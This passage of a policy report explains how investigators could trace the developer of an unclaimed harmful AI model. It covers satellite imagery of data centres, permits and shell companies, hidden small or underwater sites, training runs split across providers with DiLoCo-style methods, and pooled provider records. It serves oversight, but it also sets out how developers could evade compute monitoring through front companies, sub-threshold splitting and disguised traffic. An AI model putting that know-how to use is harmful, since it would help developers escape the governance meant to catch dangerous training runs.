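| 10 September 2026 | Oracle tells investors it has delivered six buildings | 6 | 618 MW |
| 1 November 2026 | Extrapolation from the time Building 3 took | 8 | 824 MW |

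The figure of 103 megawatts per building came from Crusoe, which built the site, and Oracle's total for six buildings matches it. Epoch AI also collected six estimates of each building's total power, including cooling. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

A Blackwell chip in these racks uses about 1.2 kilowatts, so 103 megawatts is enough for 103,000 ÷ (1.2 × 1.74), or about 49,300 chips. Each has about 2.5 times the peak 8-bit speed of an H100, so each building has roughly 125,000 H100-equivalents, close to Epoch AI's figure of 127,000. If the companies had published nothing and the estimate were off by a factor of 1.4, the true number of chips could be between 35,000 and 69,000. The difference between those two numbers is enough chips for more than ten runs like Kimi K3's.

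The dates are uncertain too, because a building can look finished long before its chips are running. Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete on 24 March 2026, two months before their estimated start. An image of the fans in motion would be better evidence. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* cites coloured smears on many of the fans at Meta's data centre in Eagle Mountain, Utah, as strong evidence that two buildings there were running. The smears appear because a satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment, and the blades move in between.

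Investigators can also use satellite images to check what companies announce. Khazna, a data-centre company in the United Arab Emirates, reported in April 2025 that the steel structures of its planned 100-megawatt site in Ajman were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found that the foundations were still unfinished that month, and that what looked like the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. Khazna had originally promised that the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025. Workers were still putting on the roof in late 2025, so police who relied on that promise would wrongly treat Ajman as a possible location for a training run at that time.

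### Finding the owner

A building's design can sometimes identify its owner. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI searched images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land. The buildings there looked like those of a known Amazon data centre in Indiana.

The name of the company behind a data centre usually comes from paperwork. Backup generators burn diesel, so an American data centre normally needs an air-quality permit. The application gives the number and capacity of the generators, and often the address, the owner and blueprints. The generators' total capacity is often close to the site's peak power, but at the largest AI sites it can be much lower. Other useful documents include building permits, tax agreements with local governments, and notices from grid operators about large new customers. In Memphis, the local utility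 published a satellite image marked with two of the substations for xAI's Colossus 1 and their capacities. The Federation of American Scientists used the larger one, at 150 megawatts, to estimate the capacity of a third substation of similar size. The utility's announcement of another 150 megawatts for the site supports the estimate.

An investigator may have to search the records of more than one state. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that xAI put gas turbines for Colossus 2 across the border in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval. Permits also describe what a company asked to do, which may not be what it did. At Colossus 1, aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35 turbines, although the available permits covered 15.

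The name on a permit may belong to a shell company. xAI applied for its Memphis turbine permit as CTC Property LLC, and Google sought tax breaks for a data centre in Midlothian, Texas, as Sharka LLC. Local officials sometimes sign agreements not to reveal the company behind a project. An investigator can look for the shell's address, lawyers and signatories in other filings, or ask the building contractors, who sometimes advertise their work.

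These searches lead to whoever built the site or owns the chips. A developer that rents 2,000 chips inside somebody else's data centre doesn't need a permit, so its name may not appear in any of the documents.

### What an image archive can recover

Cloud logs may disappear within months, but satellite images remain available for decades. Sentinel-2's archive goes back to 2015 and has a new image of most places every few days, though clouds may hide the ground. In *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers*, Janosov used this archive to date the start of construction at 19 American sites after the event. The method relies on an index of plant cover:

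- index = (near-infrared − red) ÷ (near-infrared + red)

Healthy leaves reflect near-infrared light and absorb red light. A field that reflects 40% of the near-infrared and 5% of the red has a normalized difference vegetation index (NDVI) of 0.78. After bulldozers strip the field, the bare soil might reflect 30% of the near-infrared and 25% of the red, which gives 0.09. A sudden, permanent drop in NDVI shows when the land was cleared, but the method would not work in a desert such as Ajman's, where few plants grow.

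Old images also show what a site used to be. Nikkei Asia's *Malaysia's data center boom* compares images of Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, from 2020 and 2024. Sedenak Tech Park, where ByteDance now has a presence, was a textile complex in 2020.

In tracing, an archive is mainly useful for establishing how much of a site existed during the run. Suppose, as in the earlier cloud search, that the developer of the hospital model trained it between December 2025 and May 2026. On Epoch AI's dates, only Buildings 1 and 2 in Abilene were running for most of that period. Buildings 3 and 4 started too late in the period for a two-month run, and the other four started after it ended. Police could therefore rule out six of the eight buildings. For sites that grew quickly, they would also have to use the estimate for the month of the run. Epoch AI put DayOne Nusajaya, a data centre in Johor,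 at 240 megawatts in April 2026 and at 473 megawatts six months later.

High-resolution archives have more gaps because they mostly contain images that somebody ordered. Even for Abilene, Epoch AI's page lists only five images. But an image taken after the foundations are laid and before the roof goes on can be more informative than any later one. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the foundations may show how many rows of racks the builders planned.

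### What images cannot show

In September 2026 the largest operating site was Colossus 2, with 946 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI now ranks an Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, above it, at 1,037 megawatts. A training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's draws about 3 megawatts, or about 0.3% of either site's IT power. Data centres typically use 60% to 80% of their capacity on average, so Colossus 2 may have well over 100 megawatts to spare at any time. An image of the outside could not show a 3-megawatt job starting or stopping.

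A developer could also use part of an ordinary data centre. xAI put a 17-megawatt cluster into an existing building in Atlanta owned by the data-centre company QTS. Images show no significant change outside, according to a copy of Epoch AI's data published by Globaia. The cluster has the capacity of about 11,500 H100s, more than five times what DeepSeek used for V3. Researchers know about it from other information.

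Images cannot show what the chips are computing either. Scher and Thiergart think satellites probably can't tell an AI data centre from any other kind, let alone training from inference. To tell training from inference, an investigator would need something like the pattern of power use at the meter. Infrared images can at least show whether a building is giving off heat. HotSat-2, a satellite that the British company SatVu launched in March 2026, takes thermal images day and night with pixels 3.5 metres wide. In DataCentreNews UK, a SatVu manager described such images as an objective view of activity as it happens. They could help police check a claim that a site was idle on a certain date, if the satellite happened to photograph it then.

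Finding out who used the chips is difficult even at sites that analysts know well. Google owns the chips in Omaha, but Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* labels its identification of Google DeepMind as their user "speculative". The contracts that would identify the user are often secret.

### China and Southeast Asia

On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. A year earlier, when the database had 13 sites, all in the United States, the estimate was about 15%. Most of the sites are still American, although Epoch AI accepts smaller sites abroad to balance the coverage.

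| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | Chips, by Epoch AI's estimate | Owner and user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DayOne Nusajaya, Malaysia | 473 MW | 584,000 | H100 and B300 | Chip owner unknown |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab, China | 221 MW | 123,000 | Huawei Ascend 910C | Possibly ByteDance |
| Huawei Horinger, China | 170 MW | 81,000 | Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | Huawei owns the chips |
| Alibaba Zhangbei, China | 169 MW | 32,000 | Nvidia H20 | Alibaba owns the chips and probably uses them |

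The foreign entries rest on less evidence than the American ones. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* lists only satellite images, the cooling model and the efficiency of the chips as its sources. Its latest image was almost seven months old when Epoch AI updated the page in July 2026. *Huawei Horinger* also uses company statements, but neither entry mentions permits. Satellite images still work as well in China as anywhere else. At Ulanqab, they showed that Building 9 had all its chillers and lacked only its roof, and Epoch AI expected it to start by the end of 2026, based on the pace of earlier buildings.

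The chip types in the table are the weakest part of these estimates. Satellite images don't show the chips, so Epoch AI infers them partly from which chips were available. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* therefore assumes Huawei chips, but a hall full of smuggled Blackwells would have much the same chillers outside. If Ulanqab had as much computing per unit of power as Abilene, it would have about 270,000 H100-equivalents instead of 123,000. If police found a Blackwell trace in a model's weights, the database's listing of Huawei chips would not be enough to rule out Ulanqab.

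Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* identifies the company that runs the Malaysian site and the likely chips, but not the chips' owner. The spring 2026 estimate of 282,000 H100-equivalents was enough for more than 35 clusters of the size DePue estimated for Kimi K3. Although the site is easy to see, police would need DayOne's tenant list to learn who used it.

### How small a site can hide

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* considers the largest sites very hard to keep secret, because their cooling equipment has to be outdoors, where satellites can see it, and a gigawatt site takes thousands of construction workers from many companies. About 3,000 were working at Abilene in July 2025. It therefore rejects the common comparison with the Manhattan Project. The argument is convincing for gigawatt sites, but the hospital model's developer would not have needed one.

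*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines the size at which each detection method stops working. It puts the limit for satellites at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. A data centre of that size fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers, which are rare on small buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A 1,000-chip site can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets, and a 100-chip site fits in a 12-metre container.

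Koopmanschap and Barten base their limit mainly on one test. Joshua Clymer's image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four is a small sample, and they acknowledge that more effort, or an intelligence agency, might find smaller sites. But DeepSeek's cluster, at about 3 megawatts, would have been about the same size as the largest data centre the classifier missed.

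The number of buildings to check also rises steeply when smaller data centres are included. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. These figures count only known data centres, and a hidden one could be in any building with enough electricity.

A thousand chips is enough for a serious training run, given enough time. Scher and colleagues calculate that 1,000 H100s at full speed would do 10²⁴ operations in under twelve days. 1,000 chips running at the speed DeepSeek got from its H800s would have pre-trained V3, which took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, in about 111 days.

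A developer with more chips could hide them in an existing factory. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's planned Stargate site in Lordstown, Ohio, is at a Foxconn plant that already has a substation. Reusing a plant like that would avoid some of the construction that analysts look for, although new chillers would still be visible outside. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors visit every aluminium smelter, since smelters already use as much power as a large data centre. They consider buried power lines possible but unlikely, because the digging would show up in satellite images. Even at a declared data centre, inspectors might have to compare the building with its plans to check for hidden rooms, a method that Baker and colleagues borrow from nuclear inspections.

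Someone could also put the chips under the sea. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examined a submerged cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, which would need 75 to 100 steel pods of about 2 megawatts each. Once it was running, optical and radar satellites could not see it at a depth of 35 metres, and in most coastal currents its heat would warm the surface by less than its temperature naturally varies. Building it would be much harder to hide, because only about 60 ships can lay submarine cables and most of them broadcast their positions.

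Repairs would be the main difficulty. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. Engineers often fix such faults by hand, for example by unplugging a network part and plugging it back in. At the same rate per chip, a cluster the size of DeepSeek's would stop about once a day, which might be manageable with enough spare equipment. But a developer with only 2,000 chips has easier options on land. Teague and colleagues judge that mines and ordinary industrial buildings are more likely hiding places, partly because the equipment can arrive in normal deliveries.

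Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site at the top of that range would be hard to hide. Even the low end is well above what a run like Kimi K3's needs. A developer could also spread the chips over several small sites to avoid being spotted by satellite, if the training method allows it.

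## Training runs split across sites and providers

Ordinary training doesn't work on scattered chips, because they must exchange results after every step and internet connections are far too slow for that. Since 2023, researchers have been developing low-communication training, in which groups of chips exchange updates so rarely that they can sit at distant sites. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that the company Covenant AI trained over the internet, with about a seventh of the compute that DeepSeek-V3 took. The police in the hospital case therefore can't assume the run took place at one site, or that one provider holds all the records.

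### Why ordinary training needs fast links

When many chips train one model, engineers usually give each group of chips a full copy of it. Each group processes different text and calculates a change to every weight. The groups then average their changes and apply the average, so the copies stay identical. This method, called data parallelism, requires the groups to exchange these changes at every training step.

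The exchange is large because it contains a number for every weight. For a model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits each, that is 140 gigabytes. If a step takes 10 seconds, each group needs a connection of 140 × 8 ÷ 10 = 112 gigabits per second. This is easy inside a data centre, where a single network port in one of Nvidia's Blackwell racks carries 400 gigabits per second, but a typical home connection uploads about 0.06. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3 this way over home connections would take about 5,000 years, because each of its 235,000 updates would take about eight days.

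Developers can cut the traffic by exchanging less often and by sending fewer bits for each weight.

| Method | Data per exchange | Time between exchanges | Connection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange at every step | 140 GB | 10 seconds | 112 gigabits per second |
| Exchange every 100 steps | 140 GB | 17 minutes | 1.1 gigabits per second |
| Every 100 steps, at 4 bits per weight | 35 GB | 17 minutes | 0.3 gigabits per second |

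These speeds are enough only if the chips can keep training while the data travels. Otherwise, a slow connection leaves the chips idle during each exchange. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, give the example of a training step that takes 4 seconds and an exchange that takes 60. The chips compute only 6% of the time if they exchange data after every step, but 97% of the time if they do so every 500 steps, or about every 33 minutes.

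### The DiLoCo algorithm

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced the method that most of these runs build on. It works in rounds:

1. Give every group of chips the same copy of the model and its own share of the training text.
2. Let each group train alone for a fixed number of steps (500 in the main experiment).
3. In each group, subtract the weights at the end of the round from the weights at the start.
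4. Average these differences across the groups.
5. Use the average to update the shared model. This outer update also carries over part of the changes from earlier rounds, which is called momentum.
6. Send the new shared model to every group and start the next round.

Suppose two groups start a round with a weight at 1.00. One group finishes with 0.90 and the other with 0.80, so the average decrease is 0.15. If the outer update applies 80% of that and there is no momentum yet, the shared weight becomes 1.00 − 0.12 = 0.88, and both groups start the next round from there.

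With eight groups, Douillard and colleagues got slightly better predictions than ordinary training with the same text and compute, while communicating 500 times less. Communicating every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 made the predictions only 2.9% worse. But their models had at most 400 million parameters, so the experiment was weak evidence about large ones.

*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) then measured how the results change with model size. The team trained models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, with an exchange every 30 steps, and compared their loss (a measure of prediction error) with that of ordinary training. A plus sign means DiLoCo had the higher loss.

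| Model size | 2 groups | 4 groups | 8 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

The penalty grows with the number of groups and shrinks as the model gets larger. Charles and colleagues predicted from this pattern that DiLoCo with two groups would beat ordinary training above a few billion parameters. They then trained models of 4 and 10 billion parameters, and DiLoCo beat ordinary training at both sizes.

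Making up for even a 1% higher loss takes a lot of extra compute. Epoch AI estimates from these results that going from one group to eight is like losing a third of the compute, so a developer would need about 1.5 times as much to get an equally good model. Extending the trend to 10,000 groups gives a factor of six, but that goes far beyond anything in the experiments. It may be too pessimistic for large models, since the penalty shrinks as models get larger.

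### The largest runs so far

| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Who supplied the chips | Approximate compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Approved contributors, up to 14 groups of 8 H100s | 6 × 10²² |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved contributors | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Anyone, up to 20 groups of at least 8 B200s | 4.8 × 10²³ |
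| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | Anyone, 330 machines over the run | 2.6 × 10²² |

In INTELLECT-1, by the start-up Prime Intellect, groups of chips exchanged updates every 100 steps. They trained for about 38 minutes and then spent about 8 minutes on the exchange, so the chips were training 82% of the time. In Covenant-72B, each group trained for 20 minutes and then sent only the largest 1/64 of its changes, using two bits for each change plus data giving its position. This made the data exchanged more than 146 times smaller. Lidin and colleagues report that the exchange took 70 seconds on average, which left the chips training 94.5% of the time.

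The 70 seconds is hard to reconcile with the connection speeds in the same report. At that compression, each group sent about 2 gigabytes per round and received about 37 from the other 19. At the stated limits of 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads, the upload would take almost two and a half minutes and the download about ten. The real connections were probably faster. At the stated speeds, the chips would have trained only about two thirds of the time.

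While they were training, Covenant's chips were about as fast as those in an ordinary cluster. The settings imply about 5.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each B200, if each group had eight, and SK Telecom budgeted for 5.2 × 10¹⁴ on a conventional cluster. But about 31% of the work submitted to Covenant's network went unused. On average, 24.4 groups submitted work in each round and the network used work from only 16.9 of them, because a scoring system chose the best contributions and kept spare groups ready to replace any that dropped out.

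The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, but it did worse than Llama 2 on some other tests. This is a good result for the method because Llama 2 trained on nearly twice as much text, but Llama 2 came out in 2023, so the model is far from the state of the art.

Pluralis-8B is smaller, but its contributors mostly used consumer graphics cards. *Agora* (2026), the report on the run, describes splitting the model itself, so that each machine holds only some of its layers and passes intermediate results to the next. Compressing those results cut the traffic about a hundredfold. Machines kept failing during the 40-day run, but its loss stayed close to that of a reference run in a data centre.

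Reinforcement learning is easier to split across sites than pre-training. Kryś and colleagues explain that a model may go through a thousand passes of generating attempts for every update of its weights. The machines that generate the attempts only have to receive new weights occasionally and send back text. Prime Intellect coordinated more than 800 such machines to train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters. In a provider's records, this work would look much like running a chatbot.

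### How far it can grow

Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the compute of models such as xAI's Grok 4, and Covenant-72B did not narrow that gap much. The compute used in internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the largest runs overall. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that it will, because the methods could probably work at that scale but the organisers are unlikely to gather enough chips.

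Folding@home and Bitcoin give an idea of how much computing a decentralized training network might attract. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second at its peak. At that speed, it could do about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. Bitcoin's network represents about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI chips would be enough for a training run of about 3 × 10²⁷ operations. Neither network could do the training itself, because protein simulations differ from AI training and Bitcoin machines can't train models.

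Comparisons with the largest models matter less for tracing, because a harmful model could be smaller. A run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations would be six times the size of DeepSeek-V3's and about twice the estimate for Kimi K3's. Existing networks are still too slow for a run of that size. Epoch AI put the speed of Covenant AI's network at 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, but the published settings for Covenant-72B imply only about 10¹⁷, including the work that did not count. At that run's rate of progress, V3's pre-training would have taken about a year and a half. A developer who controlled a couple of thousand chips at a few sites could do the same training much faster.

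### Who splits a run, and why

Kryś and colleagues use "distributed training" for runs that one organisation coordinates across distant sites and "decentralised training" for runs on chips that a community contributes. An investigator also needs to know whether the organisation owns the sites or rents them.

Companies that link their own sites usually do so because no single place can supply enough electricity. They can still use ordinary training, in which the sites exchange data at every step, because they can pay for dedicated optical fibre. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run across 23 American sites on a 4,800-kilometre network. Exchanging data would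 lengthen a 100-day run by at most five days, and the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the sites.

Splitting a run this way does little to hide the developer, because the same company owns or leases every site and the fibre links between them leave a record in contracts and construction permits. But an investigator has to add up the sites' computing capacity, because a developer might be able to train a model across several sites that are each too small to train it alone.

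Renting from several providers is more of a problem. Policy researchers call it compute structuring, after the practice of breaking up bank deposits to avoid a reporting threshold. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) distinguishes between parts of a run that happen at the same time and parts that happen one after another. Only parts that happen at the same time need a special method, low-communication training, because otherwise the developer can move the partly trained weights from one provider to the next.

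In an open network, tracing the chips leads to dozens or hundreds of outside contributors who did not decide what the model would be. Covenant AI, for example, chose the design and training data for Covenant-72B, so it was the developer even though others supplied chips.

### What each record shows after a split

The table compares a training run the size of Kimi K3's at one site with the same run split evenly across eight sites. It uses Will DePue's estimate of 4.3 million Blackwell chip-hours, a 90-day run and Epoch AI's penalty of 1.5 for eight groups.

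| | One site | Eight sites |
|---|---|---|
| Total chip-hours | 4.3 million | 6.5 million |
| Chips at each site | 2,000 | 370 |
| 72-chip racks at each site | 28 | 6 |
| Power at each site, with cooling | 4.8 MW | 0.9 MW |

Splitting a training run matters most when police search cloud billing records. The search for the hospital model's developer covered only customers with at least 1,000 Blackwell chips, so a customer with 370 would not appear in it. Police would have to lower the minimum, which would bring back the bank with 600 chips and the film studio whose 2,000 chips were at ten sites, along with many customers that were previously too small to consider. The smaller orders could also fall below the thresholds in reporting or licensing rules, unless the rules count linked sites together.

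The compute estimate also becomes less reliable, because a weight file doesn't show how many groups trained the model. Police could underestimate the chip-hours by a third. Low-communication training also makes chip traces in the weights a less reliable guide to which chips did the work. The groups in a DiLoCo run can use different kinds of chips, as Douillard and colleagues point out. The trace shows only which class of chip created the starting weights, which the other groups copy. A Blackwell trace would therefore be consistent with a run in which seven of the eight groups used Hoppers.

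Deliveries to several small sites are less conspicuous in sales records than one delivery of 28 racks, and a site drawing less than a megawatt is far too small for analysts to find in satellite images. Investigators can no longer rule out a developer that obtained smuggled chips only in small lots, because it could link them for a single training run.

When a training run is split across sites, the chips within each group still work in step, so each site's power draw still has the rhythm that Kimpson and colleagues' detector uses, but with smaller swings. In a large data centre, other customers' demand could hide these swings, whereas one job dominated each simulated site.

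Low-communication training can also add a slower cycle to a chip's power use. In Covenant-72B, each group stopped training for about 70 seconds in every 21 minutes to exchange updates. Software that records a chip's power only every 30 seconds would probably still detect a pause that long. The pause disappears if the chips keep training during the exchange, as in Streaming DiLoCo, a later version of the DiLoCo method.

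If the sites are in different countries, police need a separate legal request for each, and some will fail. But they don't need every request to succeed. In DiLoCo, each group of machines holds a full copy of the model and receives the new shared version after each round. A checkpoint from any one site could therefore tie the run to the unclaimed model, and a split run leaves checkpoints in more places than an ordinary one. A machine in a network like Pluralis's would hold only some of the layers, but investigators could still compare them with the same layers in the finished model.

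### Traces that splitting adds

Groups that train together must exchange data throughout the run. At Covenant-72B's settings, each group sent about 130 gigabytes and received about 2.5 terabytes a day. An ordinary training job sends almost nothing outside its data centre except saved copies of the model and the finished weights, so regular traffic like this would stand out.

The amount of data exchanged depends on the size of the model. For a model with DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion weights, Covenant's compression would give about 18 gigabytes per group per round. Police with the weight file could estimate such figures and look for them in traffic records, though they would have to guess the compression and the length of a round. If detailed logs from two providers survive, weeks of exchanges at matching times would be better evidence. If the parts of the run happen one after another, a file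 the size of the whole model instead leaves one provider just before a similar one arrives at the next.

Participants in a split run may also exchange data through a third company. Covenant's contributors uploaded their updates to storage accounts at Cloudflare, an American internet company, for the others to download. If a hidden developer did the same, one request to the storage company might reveal accounts that would otherwise take requests to every provider to find.

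A developer can sign each contract through a different company, but the money may still come from the same source, as it did when Fortune Global's transfer funded Hsu's Lenovo order. Every group also needs the same training program, and the staff who set it up may contact each provider's support desk with the same problems.

Open training networks often keep a public record. Covenant-72B was trained on Bittensor, a blockchain (a shared ledger that anyone can read) whose users earn rewards for computing. Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 participants from the ledger, but the true number may be higher because an identity on it can change hands. The ledger identifies participants only by account number, so investigators would still have to link an account to a person, for example through an exchange where that person sold the rewards. Open runs also have to recruit contributors publicly,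 and Covenant AI published copies of its model saved during training. Investigators could compare an unclaimed model with those copies.

### Pooling records between providers

Each provider sees only its own part of a split run. *Governing Through the Cloud* describes a run across one provider's data centres as relatively easy to spot, because the provider already has all the measurements. A run across several providers is much harder to spot. By the same work's calculation, a developer would need more than ten providers to stay below the reporting threshold, and would struggle to find that many with enough chips. That is reassuring about the largest runs, but the threshold in Executive Order 14110 was about thirty times DeepSeek-V3's compute, so a developer could do a run of V3's size without splitting it and still stay below the threshold.

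Seferis and Fist propose that providers share their records, either with each other or through a regulator:

1. Each provider classifies its jobs by total operations, speed and the bandwidth between machines. It labels a job as training if all three are high and as possible training if any one is.
2. Providers verify who their customers are and report the larger jobs.
3. For each customer, the regulator adds up the jobs that ran one after another.
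4. It also adds up jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a certain amount of data.
5. If a total is above the threshold, inspectors take a closer look.

Some researchers argue that even a 1,000-fold cut in communication would leave detectable traffic between the parts of a very large run. The Covenant-72B run supports this, since its exchanges were small but still came to terabytes a day. Looking for this traffic would fail only if the parts needed almost no contact, for example if a developer trained the experts of a mixture-of-experts model separately and combined them at the end. Researchers have tried this kind of training only on small models.

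A less obvious weakness is that the calculation starts from a customer's identity. If a developer rents through a different front company at each provider, the regulator sees several small customers and has no reason to add them up unless identity checks reveal the common owner. It would be safer to look for traffic between jobs first and then identify the customers.

Rahman and Tajdari also point out that the proposal depends on every provider being able to recognise training on its own chips, so it fails if customers can disguise training as something else. Seferis and Fist answer this kind of objection by arguing that a customer can add fake activity but can't remove the operations and bandwidth that training needs. Their argument works for large jobs, but when a training run is split into smaller parts, a greater number of innocent jobs look like those parts.

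Governments in the United States, Europe and China would also have to agree to exchange the data, which Seferis and Fist consider the main obstacle. Providers could start reporting voluntarily, using customer codes instead of names to protect privacy. When Seferis and Fist wrote, such reporting was only partly in place. After an attack, police could try to match records by hand, asking several providers for customers of the right size and comparing dates, owners and traffic.

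### Does splitting defeat oversight?

Kryś and colleagues think that low-communication training makes it considerably easier to split a run to avoid oversight, though they are unsure how likely anyone is to try. They note that INTELLECT-1's groups communicated only once every 38 minutes, and that a developer could probably disguise the pattern. They also worry about networks with no central operator, because a government would have no one it could order to stop the training. No training network had reached that stage when they wrote in 2025. If one did, the model it trained might have no single developer.

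They do not think this makes chips less important, because a split run needs at least as much compute as an ordinary one. Export controls therefore still limit what a developer can do. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz made a similar case in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity to train the most advanced models, even across several sites, so a government could follow those companies' chip purchases and ask cloud providers to share information. This is convincing for the most advanced models, but the list of possible owners is much longer for a model like DeepSeek-V3. Heim and Pilz also warn that a shift towards reinforcement learning could weaken their argument.

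International proposals have also had to change. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, drafted the treaty that would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. The draft counted chips at different sites as one cluster if the connection between them was faster than 25 gigabits per second. The 70-billion-parameter example above needs only 0.3 gigabits per second, so its sites could have stayed below that threshold. The draft also covered any chips that worked together on a task, but inspectors who found one small group would have had trouble proving that it was working with others.

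MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) reports that the definition of a covered cluster now also includes any with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s. In MIRI's simulations, this change nearly doubles the cost of a secret run at the scale of the most advanced models and means the run needs five times as many sites. A later MIRI paper, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), addresses the same problem. Each group of eight B200s in Covenant-72B would have exceeded the original limit anyway, since it is equivalent to about 18 H100s.

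Scher and Thiergart conclude that governments may have to monitor even fairly small data centres, because pools of about 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large run. They suggest limiting the bandwidth between each group of, say, 128 chips and the outside, so that the chips could answer users' questions but not exchange training updates. Compression makes such a limit harder to set. Covenant's groups sent only about 12 megabits per second on average, so a limit would have to be very low to stop them.

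MIRI also expects that someone would reveal a secret run at the scale of the most advanced models, because it would need tens of thousands of small sites, with technicians visiting each one. A run the size of V3's might need only a handful of sites, and far fewer people would know about it.

Baker and colleagues write that verification has to rule out hidden, scattered collections of chips. Their methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes, do not depend on the size of each site. For police, the most useful witness would be an engineer who set up the data exchange between sites, because that person would know every site, while each provider knows only its own.

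## Models that need less compute

The compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls every year, so a run that once filled a hall with servers may later fit in a few racks. A developer who needs only a few dozen chips has no reason to split a run between sites. Smaller runs also weaken nearly all the records investigators use as evidence, because most are informative only when a run is large enough to stand out.

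Training gets cheaper for several reasons. Researchers find better methods and better text, so developers need fewer operations for the same result. New chips do more operations per hour, and cloud providers charge less for chips as they age. Researchers usually express the drop in operations as a halving time, the number of months in which the compute needed for a fixed level of ability falls by half:

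- compute needed later = compute needed now ÷ 2^(months passed ÷ halving time)

### How fast the requirement falls

The best-known estimate is about eight months. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a formula to their sizes, training data and scores:

- prediction error = A ÷ (p × parameters)^α + B ÷ (d × training tokens)^β

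A, B, α and β are constants, while p and d grow every year as methods improve, which has the same effect as using a larger model and more text. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so if p and d both doubled, a developer could get the same error with a quarter of the compute. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is about 5 to 14 months. The estimate covers only pre-training, and its data end in 2023.

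Newer estimates show the compute needed falling much faster. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how quickly later developers reproduce an ability with less compute, which is also what matters for tracing. For each of a dozen scores on a general AI index, it draws a line through the models that reached the score with less compute than any before them. The median drop was 16-fold a year, which means the compute needed halved about every three months. A weighted average gave 60-fold, or a halving about every two months. But each line rests on only two to eight models, and the results range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. In the comments on the paper, a critic objected that newer models may be better prepared for the benchmarks, but still forecast a 13-fold drop over the following year for one score.

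Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* surveys published estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. Its best guess is 10-fold a year, which means the compute halves every 3.6 months. Its 80% range is 2-fold to 50-fold a year, or halving times from 12 months down to about two months.

The most recent evidence is harder to convert into a halving time. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026), which shows how well the company's base models predict unseen text from its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed 13 of these models for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. They found that prediction error fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

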